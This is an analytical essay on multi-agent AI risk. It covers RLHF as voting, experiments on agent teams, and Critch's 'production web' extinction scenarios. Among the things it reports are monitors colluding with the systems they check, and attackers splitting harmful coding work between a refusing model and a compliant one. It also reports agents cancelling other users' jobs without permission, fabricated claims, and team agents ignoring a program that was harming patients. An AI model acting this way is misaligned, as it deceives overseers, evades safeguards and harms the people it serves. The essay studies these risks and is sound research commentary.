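That condition also suggests a remedy. If Bob has to sit in the room while he demonstrates his preferences, setting the thermostat to 26 will make him uncomfortable. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*. They proved that if people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations, nobody gains by lying. Even moderate concern for those results helps. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter has a reason to consider how the others will vote under a third of all possible preferences. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also gets the option they voted for and values that as much as the group's choice. This remedy suits a robot that learns while people do real work, but is less useful for a system that just asks people what they want. Fickinger and colleagues say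 that the general problem is still open.

Chatbot developers already face a version of it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the system more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws on research showing that standard RLHF in effect combines these judgements using the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by the number of comparisons it wins.

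Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, and the other two prefer B to C and C to A. A wins three comparisons against B and three against C, for a score of 6. B wins two against A and five against C, for a score of 7. C scores 2. RLHF training therefore favours B, even though most people like A best. But if the three people who like A pretend that they prefer C to B, the scores become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both faults, insensitivity to majorities and vulnerability to manipulation, among the problems that RLHF inherits from voting. One person among thousands would have little influence, but an organised group might have a lot.

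*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that nobody can manipulate. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, in which the system picks one person at random and does what they want. Lying doesn't help, because a person's answer only matters if they are picked. But this rule misses compromises. Fickinger and colleagues mention a case in which one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second action has the highest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so a random dictator never chooses it and the total is always 0.6.

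So two developers could try to align a system with the same group of people, use different rules for combining those people's values, and get systems that behave differently. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats alignment as partly a matter of finding fair principles for doing so. This is a political problem as well as a technical one, and it would remain even with perfect information about what each person values.

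### Why systems that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Adding AI systems causes different problems from adding people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these problems into three types, according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a goal with some independence.

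| | Agents' goals | What people want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Cooperation | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| **Conflict** | Different, but partly compatible | Cooperation | The agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| **Collusion** | Usually different | Competition | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

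Hammond and colleagues illustrate *miscoordination* with an experiment on driving. They trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving to the right, as American drivers do, and another to move to the left, following Indian conventions. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Inspecting either specially trained model alone would not reveal a fault, because each follows a convention that works among drivers who share it.

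Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to solve many such problems. The driving experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but newer models can still fail to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.12. The agents chose the most popular option about equally often in both cases. The different numbers helped by stopping the members of a group from all making the same choice at once.

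In *conflict*, agents serve people whose interests differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover price wars, overfishing and every bargaining failure as well as real wars. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which helps the user but harms everyone else who wants a table. They also describe tests in which language models shared fish stocks, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the best models avoided using up the resource in only 54 per cent of runs.

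*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, as when sellers' pricing systems cooperate to keep prices high. It matters for safety because many plans for controlling powerful AI use one system to check another. The monitor could cooperate with the system it checks, and report what the humans expect to hear rather than what that system did. Two monitors that each pass their own tests may then give people false confidence.

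A person can also deliberately combine safe systems to cause harm. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which attackers tried to produce insecure computer code using two models. One was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was weaker but complied with them. With either model alone, the attackers succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When they gave the hard but harmless parts of the work to the first model and the harmful parts to the second, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

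Miscoordination should become rarer as AI improves, but Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want overall. They also note that AI systems might help people resolve conflicts by finding compromises or checking that everyone keeps to an agreement. Like Critch and Krueger, they conclude that alignment is not enough, and they argue that capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". This claim is about what is possible in some games, and it doesn't show that such games are common or that capable agents would fail to change the rules.

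*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) makes the distinction mathematically. It bounds how much a group of principals can lose, using separate measures of how well each agent's goals match its own principal's, how capable the agents are, and how compatible everyone's interests are. Even when every agent's goals match its principal's perfectly, the group can still lose because the agents aren't capable enough or because interests conflict. A bad outcome therefore doesn't show which part failed, so experiments on groups of agents are hard to interpret.

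### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) directly compared multi/single with multi/multi delegation, though it doesn't use those terms. In some runs, a single agent called the *coordinator* served all the users. In others, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The study also included "silent" teams, whose agents could not communicate directly. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement.

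The scenarios belong to four environments, in all of which the users compete for something:

- In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million units of text, and the budget is 100 million.
- In the second, four programmers want to get their changes into a shared codebase before a deadline, and there isn't time to test them all.
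- In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who loses it.
- In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group food order, restaurant table or trip, and one user has a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives the results for two Claude models. For the budget and the codebase, the figures are percentages of the value of the best possible plan. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient stranded, in scenarios where the relevant facts arrived over several calls.

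| | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared budget** | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| **Codebase** | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| **Clinic** | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team did. Silent teams did very badly there and in the budget environment, where they got only 7 per cent of the possible value with Opus 5. In the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent teams of Opus 5 agents did better than talking ones, scoring 81 per cent against 70.

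The reasons varied by environment. In the budget environment, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, one agent often placed the order too early. That agent had nearly always been sent the user's request beforehand, but had it in view when placing the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When Opus 5's failed runs were repeated with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were repeated without the rule.

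The same models, given the same users and requests, thus did much worse when the work was split among separate agents. This supports Critch and Krueger's view that multi/multi delegation deserves separate study. But the coordinator didn't face the hardest parts of multi/single delegation. Paliskara and colleagues wrote the users' requests and scored the results by a fixed formula, so nobody exaggerated a deadline to get a job run sooner or disputed how much each job was worth. Real researchers who knew that a single agent was ranking their jobs by urgency would soon claim that all of them were urgent. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what people might lose by sharing an agent, and measures only the losses from using separate ones.

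Some of the remedies also kept one agent per user. In the budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams beat the coordinator. In the clinic, giving every agent firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate across all the scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. So a group with many agents can still succeed, though Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a leader when people's agents meet by chance.

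The experiment didn't test whether the agents were intent-aligned with their own users, and the evidence is mixed. Agents from OpenAI and Qwen often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. This is inconsiderate to the other users, but it is compatible with faithfully serving one's own user, and runs with such interference usually produced more total value. Other behaviour looks worse for intent alignment. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often gave an urgent patient a later date rather than move someone's routine appointment, even though each agent was acting for the urgent patient. In the group bookings, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included a made-up claim about somebody, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers didn't check against human ones.

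Under Christiano's definition, an agent that means well and forgets to read its messages is aligned but not very competent, while one that invents facts may not be aligned. There is plenty of support here for the view that multipolar failures come from agents failing their users, and also for the view that the arrangement matters. Paliskara and colleagues describe misalignment in such groups as largely unexplored.

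### A team of agents working for one user

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the differences between users. Their agents all worked on one task with the same stated goals, which makes this a test of single/multi delegation. They compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model. One member of the team, the project manager, divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. In the basic version of the team, the coders couldn't message each other.

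In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents couldn't do both, so they had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. In the test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, so a program would have to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, it would spend an average of $1,445 per patient (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500, divided by 100).

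Teams chose money more often than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, which means about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients were sent home to die. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

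The problem did not grow with capability in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. Again they couldn't fully achieve both. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most other models had a smaller one. Nobody could have learned how a team of copies would behave by testing a model alone, and testing the team on one task would have been little help in predicting its behavior on the next. Critch and Krueger had predicted this kind of difficulty.

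Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have long studied in humans. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume someone else will. An AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. When they noticed the harm, they were more likely to explain it away, leave it to someone else or ignore it.

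Across all five models, a single agent scored on average 24 points higher than a team. Among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested, discovered and fixed the problem, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for about 84 per cent of the gap. This evidence is good but has some weaknesses. The AI model that labelled the records had information about each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, though it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

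Srinivasan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the team a group chat and having agents review each other's work, including reviews focused on safety, but none of these reliably closed the gap. It worked much better to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Telling every coder that they were responsible for safety did not work reliably.

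It is hard to say whether these agents were intent-aligned. Anthropic had trained all the models to behave well, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choices as the standard for the teams. But the instructions set two conflicting goals without indicating which mattered more. A user who cared a lot about the budget might have preferred the team's program. Almost any real hospital would prefer the single agent's, but the case for calling the team misaligned depends on assuming that the user would too.

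It also depends on what one expects of a coder with a narrow assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within one's assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work whenever it disagrees may be dangerous too. But the assistant in Christiano's definition, who is trying as hard as possible to help, would surely mention that the program was about to kill people. Christiano could therefore say that coders who noticed the harm and kept quiet were individually failing their user. That reply doesn't cover the coders who did what the manager wanted and didn't see that the program would kill patients, as it did, because nobody had asked them to test the whole program.

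## The production web stories and processes that do not depend on who acts

Srinivasan and colleagues made their team of agents safer by putting one agent in charge of safety, but nobody has that job in the economy of Critch's 2021 stories. He had argued the year before that AI systems serving many different people could endanger humanity, but he hadn't described how everyone might die. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives six accounts of how that could happen: four versions of the production web and two of a sudden war.

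### Managers go first

In the first version, which Critch labels 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that can both use ordinary language and plan. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let the software run their staff directly and even settle quarrels between colleagues.

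The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so all companies face strong pressure to adopt the software.

The most automated companies can close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. A small economy forms among automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities. It is joined by new "precision manufacturing" companies that can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most companies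 in the web, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry. Its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for good business results when the management software was new. Critch's critics later argued over whether such software could be aligned with a company's owners.

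People then lose the ability to check what the companies are doing. Banks run by humans take too long to process payments, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. This leaves government auditors without a paper trail, so they can't work out how the companies make so much so cheaply. The companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A company that was only appeasing people would stop giving them what they want once it no longer needed their cooperation.

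Meanwhile, people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes the companies hard to sue. Critch points out that competition law relies on a "consumer welfare standard", a test of whether a company's conduct harms its customers. Harm is difficult to show when prices keep falling.

By the time everyone is certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies have facilities everywhere and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

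Critch explains the early steps much more fully than the late ones. He spends several paragraphs on how the software spreads, but covers the companies' military strength with the single word "well-defended". A government that wanted to cut off a factory's electricity would need to know a lot more about those defenses. Shulman had made much the same complaint about Christiano's 2019 essay.

### Engineers, banks and a digital currency

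In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, which lets companies automate their engineers before their managers. Some companies use it to write software that negotiates with customers and suppliers. A company inside the web develops the management software later, and the rest of the story is the same.

Version 1c starts with managers again, but banks and regulators adapt. Some banks automate and keep up with the payments, so the companies don't have to abandon them. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but governments could do that only by fighting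 a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1c explains the regulators' failure better than 1a, where they simply lack information. The regulators in 1c ask for the right information, but rivalry between countries makes it hard for them to insist on it.

Version 1d takes between one and two years to reach the point of no return, and Critch calls the result a "flash economy". A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and gives away software for automated bargaining to encourage people to use it. Developers use the software to build *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), which are programs that find business deals, arrange them by email and take a share of the profits. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can very reliably predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market. Some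 run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

The DAOs then use gifts to gain goodwill. One that has done well on the stock market starts building free solar-powered houses, and by the end of the first year it is building 100,000 a day. It also runs robotic farms that feed people for free. Many homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. At the start of the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear power to give up its weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to comply.

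Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until it runs out of resources. If nothing ran short, one factory would become 6¹⁰, or about 60 million factories, in ten days. The DAOs avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it among themselves, and humans die out as in the other versions.

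This is the most detailed story, but it fits Critch's purpose least well. He wanted to describe extinction with no particular agent to blame. Here, particular DAOs manipulate the news, buy off homeowners and threaten heads of state. Many readers would blame them and say that somebody should have built them differently.

### Two flash wars

In the other two stories, two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies automatically if it detects an attack. One day a system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, humans watch the system's output, and their government has publicly instructed them to retaliate with the same force. The system malfunctions and gives them false information, and everyone dies in this story too.

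Critch accepts that one could call both wars accidents, and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only if both countries have already threatened each other with annihilation. He therefore says the practice of deterring major threats with major threats is also an essential cause. That practice is present whether a machine or a person gives the order.

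History suggests that it can matter who acts. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm, and nobody retaliated. An automatic system would presumably have retaliated. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued to threaten each other after 1983, so Critch could say that Petrov stopped one war without changing the process that might cause the next.

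Critch also thinks a slow war could kill everyone, though this is perhaps less likely, since people would have more time to make peace. He imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds increasingly lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens, until nobody is left.

### A walk to a restaurant

Critch thinks all these stories describe a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant.

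The walk is *robust* because it recovers from disturbances. If something distracts one person, the others keep going, and that person hurries to catch up. The walk is *agent-agnostic* because the people can swap roles. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route and the others tend to follow, but the person at the front may change. An observer who does not know who will lead could still predict that the group will reach the restaurant.

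It can also be easier to change the whole group's plan than one person's. To get a friend to skip the restaurant, you may have to persuade her to leave everyone else, but if you convince the group to go to the cinema, she'll probably come along. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes work similarly. If a campaigner persuades one company to keep human managers, that company loses business to its rivals, and the web forms without it. A rule that bound every company would not put any of them at a disadvantage, so it might be easier to get them to accept it.

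Critch thinks a *control loop* probably brings the process back on course after a disturbance, much as a thermostat turns on the boiler whenever a room gets too cold. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that relies on slow human decisions loses customers to faster companies, and then it either copies them or shrinks. In both cases, the economy becomes more automated again. Critch wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". It probably would, because the walkers are easy to distract but then return.

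He warns against treating a process like this as an agent with wishes. He wants people to look for control loops that don't belong to any of the companies, governments or machines in a story, because finding one may let them predict or prevent a result without knowing the details of how it would happen. He also stresses that some of these processes are good. He supports a proposal by Clark and Hadfield to have AI regulators compete in something like a market, so that regulation improves as quickly as the technology does.

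### What the variations can show

Critch compares the stories to show that competitive pressure operates in all of them. Versions 1a and 1b differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first. Versions 1a and 1c differ in whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate themselves. In each, competition rewards companies and countries that move faster, and humans lose control and die.

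The reasoning resembles that of a doctor who suspects a well because patients with different jobs and diets all drank from it. The doctor has good reason to suspect the well as long as the patients have little else in common. The companies in Critch's stories share much more than competition. In every version, they run on opaque software that developers trained to get business results, their owners never take back control, and governments fail to act together. A reader could use the same stories to argue that the software is the real cause, and Christiano more or less did.

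Critch doesn't tell a version of the story without strong competition, so readers can't compare the two cases to judge whether competition causes the outcome.

The bigger problem is that Critch chose how his stories end, whereas patients fall ill whether or not the doctor expects them to. He wrote 1b by editing 1a, with the new words in bold and the old ones struck through. In the part where governments fail to regulate the companies, he noted that the details were the same as before. This shows that an author can change the first half of the story and keep the second, but not that the real world would reach the same ending from both beginnings.

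The variations are still useful as counterexamples to some proposed solutions. If someone suggested preventing the production web by requiring companies to have human managers, 1b would be a good reply, because its automation starts with engineers. 1c shows that asking companies for better reports may not be enough either.

But a robust process has to withstand changes that would help humanity as well as changes that make no difference. Critch mostly varied details that he expected not to matter, and a sceptic would vary others. Suppose the largest economies adopted the same rules and refused to trade with any country that relaxed them. A country would then lose business by having weak rules, which would reverse the loop in 1c. Critch might argue, perhaps rightly, that such an alliance would never form or would soon collapse, but he would need evidence about how governments behave, which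 another version of the story can't provide.

Critch, who doesn't present the stories as proof, says that readers who find them fairly easy to imagine probably do so because the background market forces seem fairly realistic. If so, the case for a robust process rests on what people know about real markets, and that evidence is mixed. Critch cites research on how AI companies might race to lower their safety standards, since any company that kept its standards would fall behind. But he also cites later work by Hunt, who emphasised that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle instead, and that competition will probably work differently from one industry to another.

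### Two explanations of the same extinction

Critch's post offers two ways to explain what happens in the first three production web stories, and each suggests a different response.

| | Agent-focused explanation | Agent-agnostic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Why humanity died out** | Many agents each played a significant part, and none was mainly responsible | Competition to produce more gradually excluded humans from control, and then from existence |
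| **What might have prevented it** | Making sure that every agent strongly preferred not to sideline or kill humans | Reducing the competition to a tolerable level, and showing that new ways of dealing with one another are more cooperative |

Critch says these explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. He considers both kinds of prevention valuable, complementary and "arguably necessary". He admits that somebody still has to work out how much competition is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince the people in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

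Both explanations could be true, but either remedy might be enough if it worked well. If every powerful AI system strongly preferred that humans survive, the systems would have a reason to negotiate an end to the competition. If competition were mild, owners would have time to notice that their software was behaving badly and replace it. The best argument for pursuing both remedies is that neither is likely to work perfectly.

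Critch calls them complementary, but near the beginning of the post he also suggests that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies may not be enough to stop some of these processes, and might be harder than changing the structure of society. If so, a researcher who had to choose should often work on structure. He complains that there is little overlap between researchers who think about extinction risk in technical terms and those who study group behaviour in technical terms. He wants the first group to learn from fields such as *mechanism design*, the study of how to set rules so that people who follow their own interests produce a good result.

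### Roles, monopolies and unions

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explained "agent-agnostic" slightly differently in the comments, writing as tkgilbert. He used the term for situations in which roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. To understand how a market might fail disastrously, he would ask whether it has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He would pay less attention to what any one firm might do.

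On Gilbert's account, replacing the companies in the roles often makes little difference to the process, but changing the roles and the rules might make a lot. Critch needs this to be true, because if the process also survived changes to the rules, there would be no point in trying to redesign them.

Gilbert thinks that multipolar failure would most likely come from particular kinds of market failure, and that governments might need new grounds for enforcing competition law against AI companies. Such enforcement could work against Critch's suggestion to reduce competitive pressure. A monopoly can be slow and cautious without losing customers, and if a court breaks it up, the smaller companies that replace it may have to automate faster to survive. Existing competition law can also stop rivals from agreeing to slow down. Enforcement on the new grounds would therefore have to limit the power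 of AI companies without making them compete harder in the ways that worry Critch.

### Efficient markets and the question of agency

The forum LessWrong later held a review of its posts from 2021. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted, and Critch's post ranked 20th among the 149 posts that had received at least one review. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* ranked 18th. The votes indicate that readers valued the two stories about equally, even though Critch and Christiano explained the danger differently.

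In comments that appear in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, reviewer Adam Shimi called the post one of the most important ever written on its subject because it shows that AI could cause a catastrophe without any agent taking over the world. "It is not about agency," Shimi wrote, adding that everyone Shimi had mentored in alignment had to study the post. Another reader accepted that the post shows important structural problems, but thought that the biggest problems are about agency and that the post draws attention away from them.

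These two readers mostly disagree about priorities, and neither denies that structural problems exist. Critch partly answers them by saying that the two views are complementary, since one can study competition without denying that badly designed agents are dangerous. But researchers have limited time, so a true and interesting idea can still distract them from a more urgent one. To settle the disagreement, we would need to know how much of the danger would remain if the agents were well designed, and we can't tell that from the stories.

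Shimi also criticized almost all the stories for assuming that a large part of the economy always can make the most efficient change, and does. In these stories, managers automate their jobs as soon as they can, and banks that are too slow either automate or lose their business. But real companies, especially large ones, can be inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to changes they dislike. Shimi expected that Critch could deal with most of these factors by working on the scenarios further.

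How much the assumption matters depends on how large an advantage automation gives. Suppose automated companies and traditional companies each start with half of a market. If the automated companies' sales grow by 20 per cent a year while the others' stay level, the traditional companies will have only about 14 per cent of the market after ten years. If the growth is 2 per cent a year instead, they will still have about 45 per cent, and governments will have had ten years to watch the change and respond.

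In Critch's defence, the web needs only enough automated companies to supply one another. The rest of the economy can carry on as before, even if it is inefficient. But the automated companies must cover every essential industry. If automated builders and manufacturers still had to buy electricity from a utility with human managers, those managers could cut them off. The web would therefore become independent only once the slowest essential industry had automated, and utilities tend to change slowly.

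### The production web in TASRA

The story appeared again two years later in a more formal work, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable for the harm. Its Type 1 risk, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology that no unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating. The other five types cover technology with identifiable creators, who may have expected it to have little effect or may have built it as a weapon. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published classifications of AI risk, includes this one.

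Critch and Russell begin with a smaller example than the production web. Scientists release an algorithm that predicts things about people from public information. Employers use it to avoid hiring anyone who seems likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start stealing to meet their basic needs. The police also use the algorithm, which directs them towards unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes it predict more arrests. This control loop is clearer than the one in the 2021 stories, because each step directly causes the next and researchers could measure every step. It harms some people rather than everyone, but they claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way.

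Their production web starts with managers, as 1a did, but differs in several details. Almost every company either automates fully or closes. Those that close include some that insist on keeping human workers out of idealism and can't match their rivals' prices. That responds to part of Shimi's objection, though only by assuming that the price difference is large enough. The companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status rather than aiming loosely at maximum production. Their software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders.

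The 2023 ending is also less certain. Extinction is one possible outcome, whereas every 2021 version ended in it. People have to decide together when and how to physically stop the web. In the best case they succeed, then face decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. In the worst case they fight the automated companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

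1. AI spreads while it is helping the people who use it.
2. Companies gradually hand control to AI, because automation makes them faster and because other automated companies prefer to trade with fast partners.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop, and by how much.
4. The automated companies become self-sufficient, which leaves them with no economic reason to protect humans, and eventually they do harm.

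This account describes the process better than the earlier comparison between versions because it separates the competitive pressure in the second step from the political failure in the third. Someone who doubts the story can say which step seems unlikely. The fourth step, for example, rules out economic reasons to protect people but not legal ones.

Critch and Russell compare the production web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and can poison swimmers without needing anything from them. To explain why people might not be able to shut it down, they describe ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else and then have to protect the trees to survive. They also point out that humans built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate.

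Critch and Russell propose three remedies. Governments would regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs. One or more institutions would watch the whole "algorithmic economy", including whether companies were forming a closed web and whether humanity could still shut it down. Researchers would support this work by developing a new technical discipline that drew on engineering, economics, law and political theory. An audit of one company might find nothing wrong, because the danger would lie in how thousands of companies dealt with one another. Critch and Russell suggest that companies could report their use of computing power and communications, as they already report their use of money. These reports might reveal a production web early, but regulators in story 1c received detailed reports and still failed because countries were competing, so an oversight body would need the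 power to act in every country that mattered.

### War and votes for robots

Critch and Tsimerman return to both kinds of story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They sort possible human extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system.

Critch and Tsimerman's war between states can start without a false alarm. Countries defend their borders with millions of drones and program them with "red lines" that trigger an attack. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond too strongly and cross one of the first side's lines, which triggers a larger response. A leader who tries to stop this looks weak to voters. This is a more convincing control loop than the one in the flash wars described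 in 2021, because each attack causes the next, and better detectors would not prevent it. Critch and Tsimerman count it as intentional killing because the countries meant to kill some people, though nobody meant to kill everyone.

Their main story of unintentional extinction is close to the production web, but it also describes how people lose ownership of the machines and control of their governments. Many people come to see robots as friends and argue that it is wrong to own them. Some countries ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots, and some let AI systems run for office. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and paying only small dividends to their original creators and supporters. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so panels cover the farmland,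 and most of the remaining people starve.

In this story, competition is no longer enough to produce the ending, because legislators also have to decide to give robots rights and let them vote. Different legislators could refuse, so the ending depends more on who makes those decisions than it should in a robust agent-agnostic process, unless some other pressure would lead almost any government to the same choice.

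## Were the AI systems in the stories aligned with their owners?

In comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano asked why no automated company in Critch's 2021 stories refused to use up the air its owners breathe. Both argued that the companies' AI systems must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense, because each was failing the people it worked for.

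Kosoy could see how having many AI systems might create its own problems. Systems serving different users could end up in a tragedy of the commons, or an aligned system might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But she found neither problem in the stories. Critch answered that he did have a tragedy of the commons in mind, and asked whether she had judged the systems misaligned by the ending or by particular decisions. If she picked out a decision, he would try to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it.

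A bad ending doesn't prove that an AI system was misaligned with its owner, because two faithful advisers can each recommend dropping human review and leave both of their firms worse off. Christiano agreed that the stories contain few concrete decisions, which makes the systems hard to judge. He then asked about the decisions they do contain.

### The objection, step by step

Put together, Kosoy's and Christiano's comments amount to this argument:

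1. The owners of a company want to benefit from it.
2. A system aligned with the owners would use the company's resources to benefit them, or would explain why it couldn't.
3. The automated companies in the stories do neither.
4. So the automated companies are misaligned with their owners.

On the first premise, Christiano pointed out that hardly anyone wants a company to maximise production for its own sake. People invest in companies because they hope the money will help them live happily, stay safe and look after their children. They expect dividends they can spend and the ability to vote out a bad chief executive.

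Another commenter doubted that companies try to benefit their shareholders even now, because they try to raise the value of their shares instead. You might own shares in a company that becomes more valuable by poisoning your town, trapping you as a customer and overcharging you, or ruining another company whose shares you own. An AI system that faithfully raised the share price could therefore do its owners a lot of harm.

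This is a good reason not to give an AI system the share price as its goal, but it does little to show that the companies' systems in the stories were aligned with their owners. Under Christiano's definition, a system that raises the price by poisoning its owners isn't trying to do what they want. If most shareholders lived far away, they might vote for the poisoning, and the system would then be serving the majority, but in the production web nobody lives far enough away to escape the harm.

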